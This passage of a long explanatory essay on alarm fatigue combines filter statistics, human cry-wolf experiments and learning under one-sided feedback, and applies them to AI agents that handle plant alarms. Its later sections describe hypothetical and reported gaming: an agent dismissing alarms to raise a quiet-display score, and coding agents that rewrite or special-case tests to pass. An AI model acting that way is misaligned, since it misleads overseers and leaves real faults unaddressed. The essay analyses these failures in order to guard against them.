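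| Samples required (n) | Normal samples with a false alarm | Fault samples missed | Mean wait, in samples | New false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no delay) | 10% | 10% | 1.11 | 7,776 |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 2.35 | 778 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 3.72 | 78 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41.0% | 6.94 | Under 1 |

A delay of three samples cuts false alarms a hundredfold and adds about 2.6 seconds, which seems small for a vessel whose operator has 15 minutes to act. But the instrument would still produce 78 false alarms a day, more than half of the 144 alarms a day that EEMUA regards as a reasonable average from all sources, so it probably needs n = 5 or a better sensor.

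The 27.1% is the share of samples during a fault when the alarm is silent, not the share of faults that the operator never hears about. If the fault lasts, the alarm will eventually sound, and in this case it does so within six samples about 95% of the time. It then drops out whenever a reading dips below the limit and needs three more high readings to return. Adding an off-delay of three samples largely prevents these dropouts. With both timers, the false-alarm share and the missed share are each about 0.33%, although the mean wait for the first alarm remains 3.72 samples. Kondaveeti modelled the timers as Markov chains (systems whose next state depends only on the present one) and also found the combination much more accurate than either timer alone.

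*Computation of Alarm Relevant Probabilities Using Geometric Random Variable Modeling* (2017) derives the probability that an on-delayed alarm will sound with various delays. If an interlock will trip at a known time, an engineer needs these probabilities more than the average delay, to know how likely the alarm is to sound before the trip.

A long delay can hold back an alarm for much longer than its set time. The standards' starting point for level and temperature alarms is 60 seconds, according to Kondaveeti. At one reading a second, the alarm sounds only after 60 high readings in a row. If each reading has a 90% chance of being high (q = 0.9), that takes about 5,555 readings on average, or more than an hour and a half. A tank that keeps filling will soon push q close to 1, which brings the delay down to about a minute. The risk is a fault that hovers around the limit, since every dip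 below it resets the timer.

### When the noise comes in bursts

Real readings are seldom independent. A pressure that is a little high one second will probably be a little high the next, and a vibrating pipe may disturb a sensor for half a minute at a time.

Suppose one normal reading in ten still exceeds the limit, but a reading that follows a high one has an 80% chance of being high too. The chance of three high readings in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%, instead of 0.1%. The on-delay therefore removes about a third of the false-alarm time, rather than the 99% calculated from the formula.

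Correlation during a fault, by contrast, reduces the share of samples the alarm misses. If q is still 0.9 but a high reading is followed by another 98% of the time, the alarm is active on 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 86.4%, of the samples, and the missed share falls from 27.1% to 13.6%. The mean wait rises only slightly, to about 3.85 samples if each reading depends only on the one before, because a fault that begins with low readings now takes longer to produce high ones. So in this example bursts make the on-delay much less useful without adding much to the wait. Lengthening the delay to compensate would make the wait longer.

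Wang and colleagues note that researchers have worked out exact error rates for deadbands, delays and filters only for a single measurement with independent readings, and that the rates are hard to establish in other cases. An engineer can avoid this problem by using the alarm log directly. Kondaveeti plotted how long each occurrence of one alarm had lasted and found that over half had cleared within five seconds, so an on-delay of five seconds would have prevented them, whether or not the readings were independent. In the Shandong unit, an alarm on the spread between 54 temperature sensors sounded 105 times in an hour and never lasted more than two one-second samples, so an on-delay of three samples would have removed all 105 alarms.

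The log gives only the benefit in these cases. To get q, the engineer needs readings from real faults, which are rare, or from a simulator, which may be inaccurate. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on designed disturbances, holding false positives to 0.1%. On a simulated chemical process, the classical statistical detectors detected every instance of six of the seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels. On data from a real sodium facility, detection rates fell by different amounts for different detectors, and neural networks had the lowest rates. Some of the gap may come from the two plants running different processes, but a value of q from a simulator still needs to be checked on the plant.

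Even so, other people can check a filter. An engineer who adds an on-delay has to write down n. A colleague can then estimate p from a quiet week, replay recorded faults to see how late the alarm would have been, and object if it would have been too late. Cruder rules can be checked too. Rockwell Automation's *About chatter detection* describes a device that treats an input as defective and ignores its data once the input changes state a set number of times in a set period. A real event on that input could go unrecorded while its data is ignored, but anyone can read the two settings and test them.

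Someone who decides that an alarm is a nuisance usually provides nothing comparable. In the table's terms, always dismissing an alarm is equivalent to an infinite on-delay, with no false alarms and every fault missed. The operators at Belle never had to state their judgment in that form, and an AI agent that has learned the same habit would not have to either unless someone required it.

### What the log leaves out

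Even a long log from the paper mill would not show which dismissals were right, because its entries did not record whether the condition was real or whether anyone responded. Each entry had only five fields: the time, the area, the instrument's tag number, a description and the type of message. Other systems also log acknowledgements and some operator actions, but according to Wang and colleagues, many actions never reach the database, and software has trouble matching the recorded ones to particular alarms.

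Researchers have tried two ways around this. The first is to count any alarm that no operator acted on as a nuisance alarm. That is circular here, because an operator who ignores a real alarm takes no action either. The rule would have counted the burst-disc alarm at Belle as a nuisance because the operators wrongly ignored it.

The second, which Wang and colleagues consider more feasible, is to link alarms to consequences and treat an alarm as a nuisance if no harm followed. This fails in the other direction, because a real alarm looks false when the operator prevents harm by opening the bypass in time. It also fails for faults that have not caused harm yet. Metrorail's faulty track circuits could misread the track many times before two trains were in the wrong places.

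Combining the two rules helps somewhat, but it still doesn't always separate false alarms from real ones. Suppose the high-pressure alarm sounds, nobody touches the controls and the pressure returns to normal. The alarm log would be the same whether the reading was noise, the automatic controller corrected a real rise in pressure, or a worker outside freed the sticking valve by hand and told nobody.

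Outside evidence can separate them. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) first groups historical alarms by the plant fault that caused them, and notes that operators' logs and incident reports often record those faults. Even more elaborate analysis has limits if it uses only the alarm messages. In *LMT*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to infer possible causal links between events from the wording of alarms. They then check those links against the timestamps, because a language model can wrongly label events that often occur together as cause and effect.

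Xiao and colleagues also observe that records of any one kind of alarm event tend to be few, because engineers often stop the system and diagnose it soon after an alarm. The diagnosis would supply the missing information, but engineers make one for alarms that somebody took seriously, so ignored alarms are the least likely to have one. An agent trained on such a log, with "no action taken" as the label for a false alarm, would learn which alarms earlier operators had ignored, including any they were wrong to ignore.

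## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

Plant logs rarely record which alarms were real, but experimenters know which of their own alarms are. Psychologists have used laboratory experiments to study the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond slowly to later ones or stop responding. The effect is easy to produce, and letting people check whether an alarm is real is a fairly easy way to prevent it, at least in a laboratory.

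### Matching the odds

In the book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz treated the damage from a false alarm as a loss of credibility: when a threatened danger fails to arrive, people take the next warning less seriously. In one series of experiments, participants faced an electric shock preceded by three warnings, A, B and C, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz studied both their fear and their protective behaviour, and tried to separate the effects of false alarms on the two. The results on behaviour are more relevant here because an agent could stop acting on warnings without ever having been afraid.

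In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often 138 students responded to alarms while doing a demanding task that required coordination. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

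Matching means responding to alarms at the same rate that they are real. If one alarm in four is real and nothing distinguishes the real ones, someone who matches responds to a random quarter of them and is right 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5%, of the time. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time but catches no real alarms, while matching catches a quarter of them. Matching may therefore still be the better policy if a missed fault is much worse than a wasted response.

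Bliss (1993) studied 138 students for the doctoral dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* and found that an alarm's criticality changed response rates only modestly. Marking an unreliable alarm as urgent is therefore unlikely to make people respond much more often.

### How a good detector gives mostly false alarms

An operator who has just heard an alarm needs to know what share of such alarms are real. Researchers call this the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the detector and also on the base rate, which is how common real faults are. If b is the base rate, h the share of faults that set off the alarm, and f the share of normal cases that set it off wrongly, then

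PPV = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

A detector might catch 99% of faults and wrongly flag only 1% of normal readings. If one reading in 1,000 comes from a fault, only about 9% of its alarms will be true (this share is its positive predictive value, or PPV). Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds can have a low PPV. In their experiment, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the warnings were true, but slowed down markedly when only 25% were.

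Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. That figure is easy to misapply to alarms. If reliability means the share of all judgments that are correct, the detector above scores 99%, because silence is nearly always correct. Operators could still end up ignoring a detector that scores far above 70%.

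### When people cannot check the alarm

The most detailed evidence comes from four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). About six containers of product a minute passed through a quality check, where a red light meant the product was bad and a green light meant it was good. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order chemicals.

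In every group, the detector caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how often a container was bad. When about one container in twenty was bad, 10% of the alarms were real, and when about four in five were bad, 90% were. Any difference in how people treated the alarms therefore came from the base rate of bad containers.

The 56 participants in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. When 90% of alarms were false, they responded to only about 16% of them by the second half of the test. When 70% or more were real, they responded to nearly all.

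On average, the groups with the less reliable alarms seemed to respond about as often as the alarms were real, as Bliss's students had, but individuals varied widely. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly every one. Similarly, if an agent had a 50% response rate over many test runs, it might have ignored every alarm in half of them.

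Tiredness probably explains little of this. The two test blocks lasted about 13 minutes each, and the researchers had told participants beforehand how many alarms would be false. The scoring is a better explanation, because a correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the error was a missed fault or a needless rework. Without a way to tell real alarms from false ones, participants would score best by ignoring all of them whenever fewer than half were real. Ignoring them also left more time for ordering chemicals. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found a similar trade-off among student pilots. As traffic alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less and did better at the flying task they were performing at the same time.

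So the experiment partly measured how closely people followed an incentive. Manzey and colleagues do not recommend ignoring alarms in real plants, where a missed fault and a wasted response don't carry equal penalties. When nobody can check an alarm and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, they recommend requiring people to respond every time, which is the usual rule for collision-avoidance alarms in airliners.

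### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action while it is silent. In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed faults mainly reduce reliance. An operator may therefore ignore an alarm that often sounds falsely but still trust that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

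The first chemical-plant experiment fits this account. When at least 86% of the green lights were correct, every participant relied on them, no matter how many of the red lights were false. In the group where only 41% of the green lights were correct, two people began treating nearly all green lights as alarms. However, Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments in which false alarms also reduced reliance.

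An agent that starts work only when an alarm arrives must rely on the alarm system. It cannot notice a fault the system misses, because nothing prompts it to look.

### When people can check

In the other three experiments, participants could look at data that showed whether the container was actually bad, but checking took time away from their other work.

| Conditions | Participants | Behaviour when 90% of alarms were false |
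|---|---|---|
| No check possible | 56 | Responded to about 16% of alarms in the second half |
| Check takes about 8 seconds | 80 | Checked almost all alarms; nobody ignored 90% or more |
| Check takes about 14 seconds | 60 | Still mostly checked |
| Shorter check, with an extra task to do | 60 | Ignored most alarms; 3 of the 12 people in this group ignored over 90% |

When people could check whether an alarm was real, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared, even though most checks confirmed that the alarm was false. Nearly doubling the time for a check made little difference. The effect came back when people had a third task, but only for the least reliable alarms. When 30% of alarms were real, checking was still the most common response.

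In the second experiment, where participants could check alarms, they made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were real, but on just 82% when 70% were real, because they often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking. Checking took time, and participants whose alarms were real half the time or less completed about 61 chemical orders per block, compared with about 75 in the experiment without checks.

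People were also more cautious than the scoring required. Ignoring an alarm that is 90% likely to be false carries the same 10% risk of error as acting on one that is 90% likely to be real. Participants usually accepted the risk of a needless rework but checked to avoid a miss, though either error lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story made a miss feel worse, or that people are generally more comfortable following an alarm than ignoring it.

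An agent trained only to maximize that score would have no obvious reason to be so careful. A language model might have learned some of this caution from human writing, but these experiments on people cannot establish that.

### Air traffic controllers and their alerts

The cry-wolf effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. An air traffic conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 of these alerts from American centres that handle aircraft flying between airports. They used recorded flight paths to judge which alerts were true and whether the controller had acted.

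Of the alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that responses were slower at those centres. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version of the study, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and also reports that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

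The best explanation is probably that controllers were not depending on the alerts. They watched the traffic themselves and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, also found that when controllers acted, they usually acted before the alert. Controllers did not respond to most alerts, and many alerts were so brief that the problem must already have been resolved. A controller who doesn't respond to an alert may already have dealt with the aircraft, but this would look like neglect in an alarm log.

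When a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied less with its alerts, which supports this explanation. Such conflicts were harder for them to check themselves, and their behaviour became somewhat more like that of the participants who couldn't check at all.

But the study is not strong evidence against the laboratory results. Even at the highest false-alert rate, 42% of alerts were true, just above the 39% at which Getty's participants still responded quickly, so the laboratory results gave little reason to expect much neglect at these centres. Also, only about 270 of the alerts were true, so a small increase in missed ones could easily have gone unnoticed.

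Other air traffic systems have much worse alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reported that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts at one West African centre to be false. Those alerts would be a far harder test of whether controllers keep responding, but two true alerts in 11 months are too few to measure much. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of American en-route conflict alerts were nuisances. The estimate relies partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't also show whether they were right not to respond.

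Tornado warnings are a useful comparison because a household usually has a poor view of the danger. About 74% of American warnings over a five-year period were false, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). Earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found no cry-wolf effect, but some later analyses did, including one that linked high false-alarm rates to 29% to 40% more deaths and injuries. In the 2015 paper's own survey, a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but it did not predict how frequent they thought false alarms were. People's behaviour can apparently follow the rate even when their stated beliefs do not, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of how much it trusts an alarm.

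### What an agent would share with these people

Some causes of the cry-wolf effect, such as the base rate of real alarms at a plant, do not come from human weakness. If 9% of a sensor's alarms are real, an agent that reads every alarm without tiring will learn the same rate as a careful operator, probably sooner. The agent would be right that these alarms are usually false, but it could still make a mistake by dismissing the next one without checking it.

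Responding to an alarm has drawbacks for agents too, though not in the same proportions as for people. An agent can read a second gauge in an instant, so it should be in the same position as the participants who could check and almost always did. But some checks require sending a technician to the vessel, and some responses mean waking a supervisor or stopping the feed. If the agent loses points for each of these and faces no comparable penalty for a missed fault, it has the same incentive as the participants who ignored nearly every alarm.

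Tiredness and being startled by an alarm do not carry over from people to software agents. Divided attention mostly doesn't either, since software can read many alarms at once. But if an owner allowed the agent only a few checks an hour, it would have to choose which alarms to leave unchecked, and the effect would be something like that of the extra task.

Distrust might also spread from one alarm to another. Diack and colleagues raise the possibility that frequent false conflict alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms with the same sound. An agent can easily tell two tag numbers apart, but it might still treat similarly worded alarms alike. These studies don't test that.

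Of the causes, learning from outcomes depends most on how people set up the agent. Participants in the chemical-plant experiments heard a buzzer after every wrong decision during practice, so someone who ignored a real alarm found out immediately. At DuPont Belle, by contrast, the leak went on for five days before another alarm revealed it.

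## Why a learner can settle on ignoring real alarms

An operator at Belle could have found out whether the rupture disc had burst by going to look at it, but not by ignoring the alarm. A learner that gets this information only when it checks can end up ignoring real alarms permanently, even if it draws sensible conclusions from everything it sees.

### When ignoring is the cheaper choice

Suppose an alarm has a probability P of being real. Investigating it costs C. Ignoring it costs L if it is real and nothing if it is false, so the average cost of ignoring it is P × L. Ignoring is therefore cheaper when

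P × L < C, or equivalently P < C / L

*Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasting, traces this cost-loss rule to the early twentieth century. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version for machine learning, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.

Under the rule, it can be right to ignore an alarm that is occasionally real. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. If nothing distinguished the attacks from the other alerts, investigating an alert would be worthwhile only if missing an attack were more than 10,000 times as bad as making a check.

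A check that finds a real fault may cost more than one that finds nothing, because someone then has to stop the feed and make a repair. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives such checks a separate cost. This often changes the threshold for P only slightly. If a check that finds nothing costs 1, a fault found in time costs 50 and a missed fault costs 500, the threshold is 1/451 instead of 1/500.

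Estimating P is harder. The learner has to do it from experience, and its own decisions determine what experience it gets.

### Learning only from the alarms it checks

With one-sided feedback, a learner finds out whether an alarm was real only by investigating it. Researchers in several fields have studied this problem under different names.

Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting, after *Apple tasting* by Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000). A learner inspects apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Apple Tasting* that tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out which discarded apples were good. Grant and Leslie give the example of credit card fraud, where a company can quickly learn whether a payment was fraudulent only by investigating it.

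Statisticians call labels selective when a decision determines whether its outcome is observed. In the example from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), if a judge denies bail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have missed a hearing. Automated triage of security alerts has the same structure. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes triage in which an escalated alert goes to an analyst, while a dismissed alert gets no further review.

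Psychologists and economists call a related problem the hot stove effect, a term from *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001). The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, hot or cold. A learner that avoids options that have gone badly will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying the options it overrates, but not its underestimates.

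This can happen even if the learner doesn't stop sampling altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which the true average payoff is zero. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first average is +1, ten more samples bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. If it is −1, one more sample brings the expected overall average up only to −2/3. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, about 59% of learners finish with a negative average.

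Bayesian learners, who account for how much data they have, are less prone to this bias but still show it. Their beliefs are correct on average, yet between 53% and 58% of them ended up too pessimistic in Denrell's simulations. Similarly, a learner that checks an alarm source less often after a run of false alarms tends to underrate it as a result. Denrell notes that this kind of bias can arise without motivated reasoning or flawed information processing.

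### How an agent gets stuck

Suppose an agent pays 1 to investigate an alarm and 500 for missing a real one. Its threshold is 1/500, or 0.002. For a new alarm source it starts with a Beta(1,99) belief, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a probability. This one amounts to having already seen one real alarm and 99 false ones, so its mean is 0.01. After n investigations, s of which found a real fault, the agent's estimate is

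(1 + s) / (100 + n)

The estimate starts at 0.01, well above the threshold, so the agent investigates. If every alarm proves false, the estimate falls to 0.002 after 400 alarms. The 401st lowers it to 1/501, just below the threshold, and the agent stops investigating. After that, n and s no longer change, so the estimate stays at 1/501 however many real alarms arrive.

Suppose the true rate is 0.005. The average loss is then 2.5 from ignoring an alarm and 1 from investigating it, so the agent should have kept investigating. But the chance that 401 alarms in a row are all false is 0.995^401, or about 13%, so that share of agents stops investigating without having seen a real alarm.

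Other agents get stuck later, because each real alarm they find lets them make another 500 investigations before stopping. An agent can stop at the 901st investigation if it has found one real alarm, or at the 1,401st if it has found two. These two stopping points add about 2.2 and 0.6 percentage points. The total across all stopping points is 16.6%, or about one agent in six.

When the agent stops checking, it correctly calculates, given what it knows, that ignoring the next alarm will save it an expected 0.002, or one five-hundredth of the cost of a check. But it puts no value on what that check might teach it. The agent still believes there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above the threshold, so it is giving up a good deal of potentially useful information for a very small saving.

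An agent that planned ahead would go on checking for longer. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, shows that in the simplest case the best policy starts with a lenient threshold and tightens it as results accumulate. Here, the agent would at first investigate some alarms that don't seem worth the effort. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of a closely related problem, notes that even an optimal learner may stop before finding the truth if it gives less weight to future losses than to present ones.

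### How much depends on the numbers

Modest changes to the numbers in the example change the 13% substantially. In each row below, the true rate is 0.005, a check costs 1, and investigating still has the lower expected cost.

| Starting estimate | Cost of a miss | False alarms in a row before the agent stops | Agents that stop without seeing a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 250 | 151 | 47% |
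| 0.01 | 500 | 401 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 901 | 1% |
| 0.0025 | 500 | 101 | 60% |

(The last row uses a Beta(1,399) belief.) An agent that correctly treats a miss as a catastrophe would hardly ever get stuck this way at this true rate. The risk is greater for alarms of moderate importance, for agents whose designers set the penalty for a miss too low, and for agents that start with low trust in the alarm.

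General theorems can show that a well-meaning agent could learn to ignore real alarms, but they don't establish how often this happens either. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) prove exactly when a learner that always takes the option that currently looks best can get stuck forever, but they add that the chance may be very small. Finding the frequency would require measuring the true rates, the agents' starting beliefs and how they update those beliefs.

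The example also assumes that the true rate never changes, which understates how easily the agent can go wrong. Suppose that only one alarm in 1,000 is real at first, so ignoring them all is correct. A valve then wears, and the rate rises to one in 100, which is high enough that the agent should investigate. An agent that has stopped investigating cannot notice the change, so it can keep ignoring real alarms even if the alarms it investigated earlier reflected the true rate at the time.

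### What would get it looking again

Misses with visible consequences can lead an agent to stop ignoring alarms. If every missed fault trips an interlock and the agent is told, it gets the same information by ignoring alarms as by investigating them, though with much greater losses. At a true rate of 0.005, the first miss would take 200 alarms on average. As results accumulated, the agent's estimate would rise towards 0.005 and it would start investigating again.

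Slivkins and colleagues explain why it matters whether misses are visible. A learner gets stuck on what they call a decoy, a mistaken model of the world that correctly predicts the results of the action it recommends. An agent that believes an alarm is nearly always false expects to see no losses from ignoring it, and if misses are invisible, it sees none. If misses are visible, the agent sees an average loss of 2.5 per ignored alarm and can no longer believe that the loss is less than 1.

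Learning about some of its misses may not be enough to correct the agent. Suppose people trace only one miss in five back to the alarm the agent ignored, and the agent counts every other ignored alarm as false. It would then see a rate of real alarms of 0.001, half its threshold, and more experience would make it more confident in its mistake.

Continuing to investigate some alarms that look worthless is safer. Grant and Leslie recommend one way to do this, Thompson sampling. For each alarm, the agent draws a rate of real alarms at random from its current belief and acts as if that rate were true. After 401 false alarms, the draw would exceed 0.002 about 37% of the time, and the agent would investigate in those cases. After 2,000, it would investigate 1.5% of alarms. The probability of investigating falls as false alarms accumulate, but it never reaches zero.

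The original apple-tasting work also offers a remedy, which Raman and colleagues summarise. It takes a learner designed for full feedback and makes it taste at random some of the apples it would have discarded. Suppose that with full feedback the learner would wrongly taste at most M₊ apples and wrongly discard at most M₋. Over T apples with one-sided feedback, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

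M₊ + 2 × √(T × M₋)

With M₋ = 1, the second term is 200 mistakes in 10,000 apples, or 2%, and 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%, so the learner keeps improving. However, the formula counts a wasted check and a missed fault equally, and it holds only if some fixed rule sorts the apples perfectly. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that the same kinds of task are learnable without randomness.

Variety in the alarms can also help. If an agent learns one rule for many alarms, investigating a high-pressure alarm on one vessel can correct its view of alarms on other vessels. Slivkins and colleagues find that a learner with no deliberate exploration can succeed when circumstances vary enough and a simple formula links them to outcomes. When the link is looser, such a learner fails in almost all cases.

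Putting a new agent on each shift doesn't guarantee that one of them will eventually check an ignored alarm. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of short-lived agents that each make a few decisions after reading the full record left by their predecessors. However many decisions each agent gets, there is some chance that the whole series abandons the better of two options after a limited number of tries. The model doesn't describe alarms, but the same reasoning applies to them, because each new agent inherits the same record and so the same belief. The paper concludes that exploration has to be prompted from outside, which in a plant could mean a time limit after which someone must re-examine each silenced alarm.

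Some agents can't get stuck this way. A language model with fixed weights and no record of earlier alarms has the same belief at the thousandth alarm as at the first. It could still have learned to ignore real alarms during training, and an agent with a memory could pick up the habit from its notes.

### A score that counts alarms or escalations

A plant might score its agent on how few alarms remain on the display or how seldom it wakes the supervisor, with no penalty for missed faults. An agent that dismissed every alarm to raise this score would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The agent's estimates of how likely each alarm is to be real may already be exact, so making it investigate more would not fix the problem.

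A penalty for misses helps only to the extent that people detect them. Say the agent loses 1 point for each escalation and 500 for each miss, but people detect only one miss in ten. The expected penalty for a miss is then 50 points, which raises the probability at which the agent escalates an alarm from 0.2% to 2%. It would dismiss an alarm with a 1% chance of being real, even though the plant loses 5 points on average from dismissing it and would lose only 1 from escalating it.

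An agent learns to ignore real alarms this way only if its score undercounts misses and it trains long enough to discover that dismissing alarms raises that score. The remedy is to train and test the agent on alarms that designers already know to be real or false, such as those from recorded or simulated faults, and to penalize each miss in full. These alarms need to include some from unfamiliar faults. In an experiment on security alerts, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that reward-trained models wrongly closed 43% to 86% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types, compared with 36% for the model they started from.

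### Copying past dismissals

An agent that learns only from operators' records, with no score for quiet and no experience of its own, may also copy their wrong dismissals along with the right ones. Testing it on more of the same records won't reveal the problem, because the test counts agreement with the operators as success. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

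This assumes that the designers treat a past dismissal as proof that the alarm was false, which is a reasonable shortcut if the operators usually checked before dismissing alarms. Agreement among operators may add support, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explores using consistent expert decisions to fill in missing outcomes. But if each operator learned from the last one that a certain alarm is junk, they are repeating one opinion rather than judging the alarm independently.

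Better labels would stop the agent from copying operators' mistakes. Designers can train it only on alarms that somebody diagnosed, though these will mostly be the ones that looked serious. Or they can have someone investigate a random sample of the alarms that operators would normally dismiss. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest a test that takes less work. For alarms, designers would look at the operator who investigates the most, take the alarms that this operator traced to real faults, and count how many the agent would have dismissed. The comparison is fair only if operators receive similar alarms, and it can't help with an alarm that all of them ignore.

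Retraining can make the habit outlast the people who started it. Once the agent is working, its own dismissals enter the log. If its designers train the next version on that log, the new version learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

### Notes that label a source as noise

Many agents keep written notes between tasks. After five false alarms in a night, an agent might write that a transmitter is noisy and its alarms can be ignored. But in the earlier example, five false alarms would lower the estimate only from 0.01 to about 0.0095, still far from the threshold. The note doesn't say that it is based on only five alarms, so the next agent to read it may treat a weak suspicion as a fact. Later dismissals can then seem to confirm the note, because sixty ignored alarms with no known consequences look much like sixty false alarms.

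For this to happen, the agent has to trust the note more than the evidence warrants, and the note has to remain in use after the conditions that made it true have changed. The closest records of how such notes accumulate come from people. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raises too many false alerts, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a particular circumstance. For example, one rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Upgrades to Microsoft's Defender antivirus kept setting it off, so a maintainer excluded all deletions by machine accounts.

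Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Many may have been worth keeping, since a harmless program can keep setting off a rule for years. But exclusions lasted just as long when they applied to the collection's only rule for a given method of attack, which suggests that maintainers were not reviewing the riskiest ones first. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that nobody is responsible for removing an exclusion, although somebody has the job of adding it when the noise appears.

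An agent could write such notes much faster than a person, and many agents could share them. A safer note would record how many alarms the agent checked, what it found and when the note expires. The note should also lapse when a technician replaces the transmitter, because its evidence came from the old transmitter.

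## Experiments on what agents learn from rewards, records and other agents

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to test whether AI agents pick up habits like these. Systems have learned from records of past decisions to dismiss actual alerts, although these were computer-security alerts rather than plant alarms. Most of the evidence on rewards, and all of the evidence on habits spreading between agents, comes from programming tasks in which agents cheat on a test. None of these experiments checked whether an agent keeps ignoring alarms because it no longer finds out which ones are real, so this possibility is still theoretical.

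### How a failing test resembles an alarm

A software test runs code on some input and compares the result with an expected answer. A failing test resembles an alarm because it signals that something is probably wrong and that somebody should respond. A coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, should normally respond by fixing the code. But it can also remove the failure by changing the expected answer, much as an operator might raise an alarm limit. Or it can special-case the test by writing code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer without working it out, which is more like rigging the pressure transmitter to read 8 bar.

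The comparison has limits. People usually ask a coding agent to make the tests pass, whereas an operator's job is to keep the plant running safely, and a quiet alarm display is at best a sign of that. A coding agent can rerun a test and see in seconds whether the failure has gone, but an agent that dismisses an alarm may never learn whether it was real. Dismissing an alarm also takes none of the skill needed to cheat on a test.

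In many of these experiments, researchers deliberately used incorrect tests. An incorrect test corresponds to a nuisance alarm, and the agent should leave it failing and report it. An agent that cheats on such a test silences a false signal without permission. In a plant, doing so could hide a faulty sensor from the engineers who would repair it, but it is a different mistake from dismissing a real warning.

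### Coding agents faced with a wrong test

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass them. They took the tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained puzzles, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software projects. In one version of each task they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written task description and not to modify the tests, so every pass counted as cheating.

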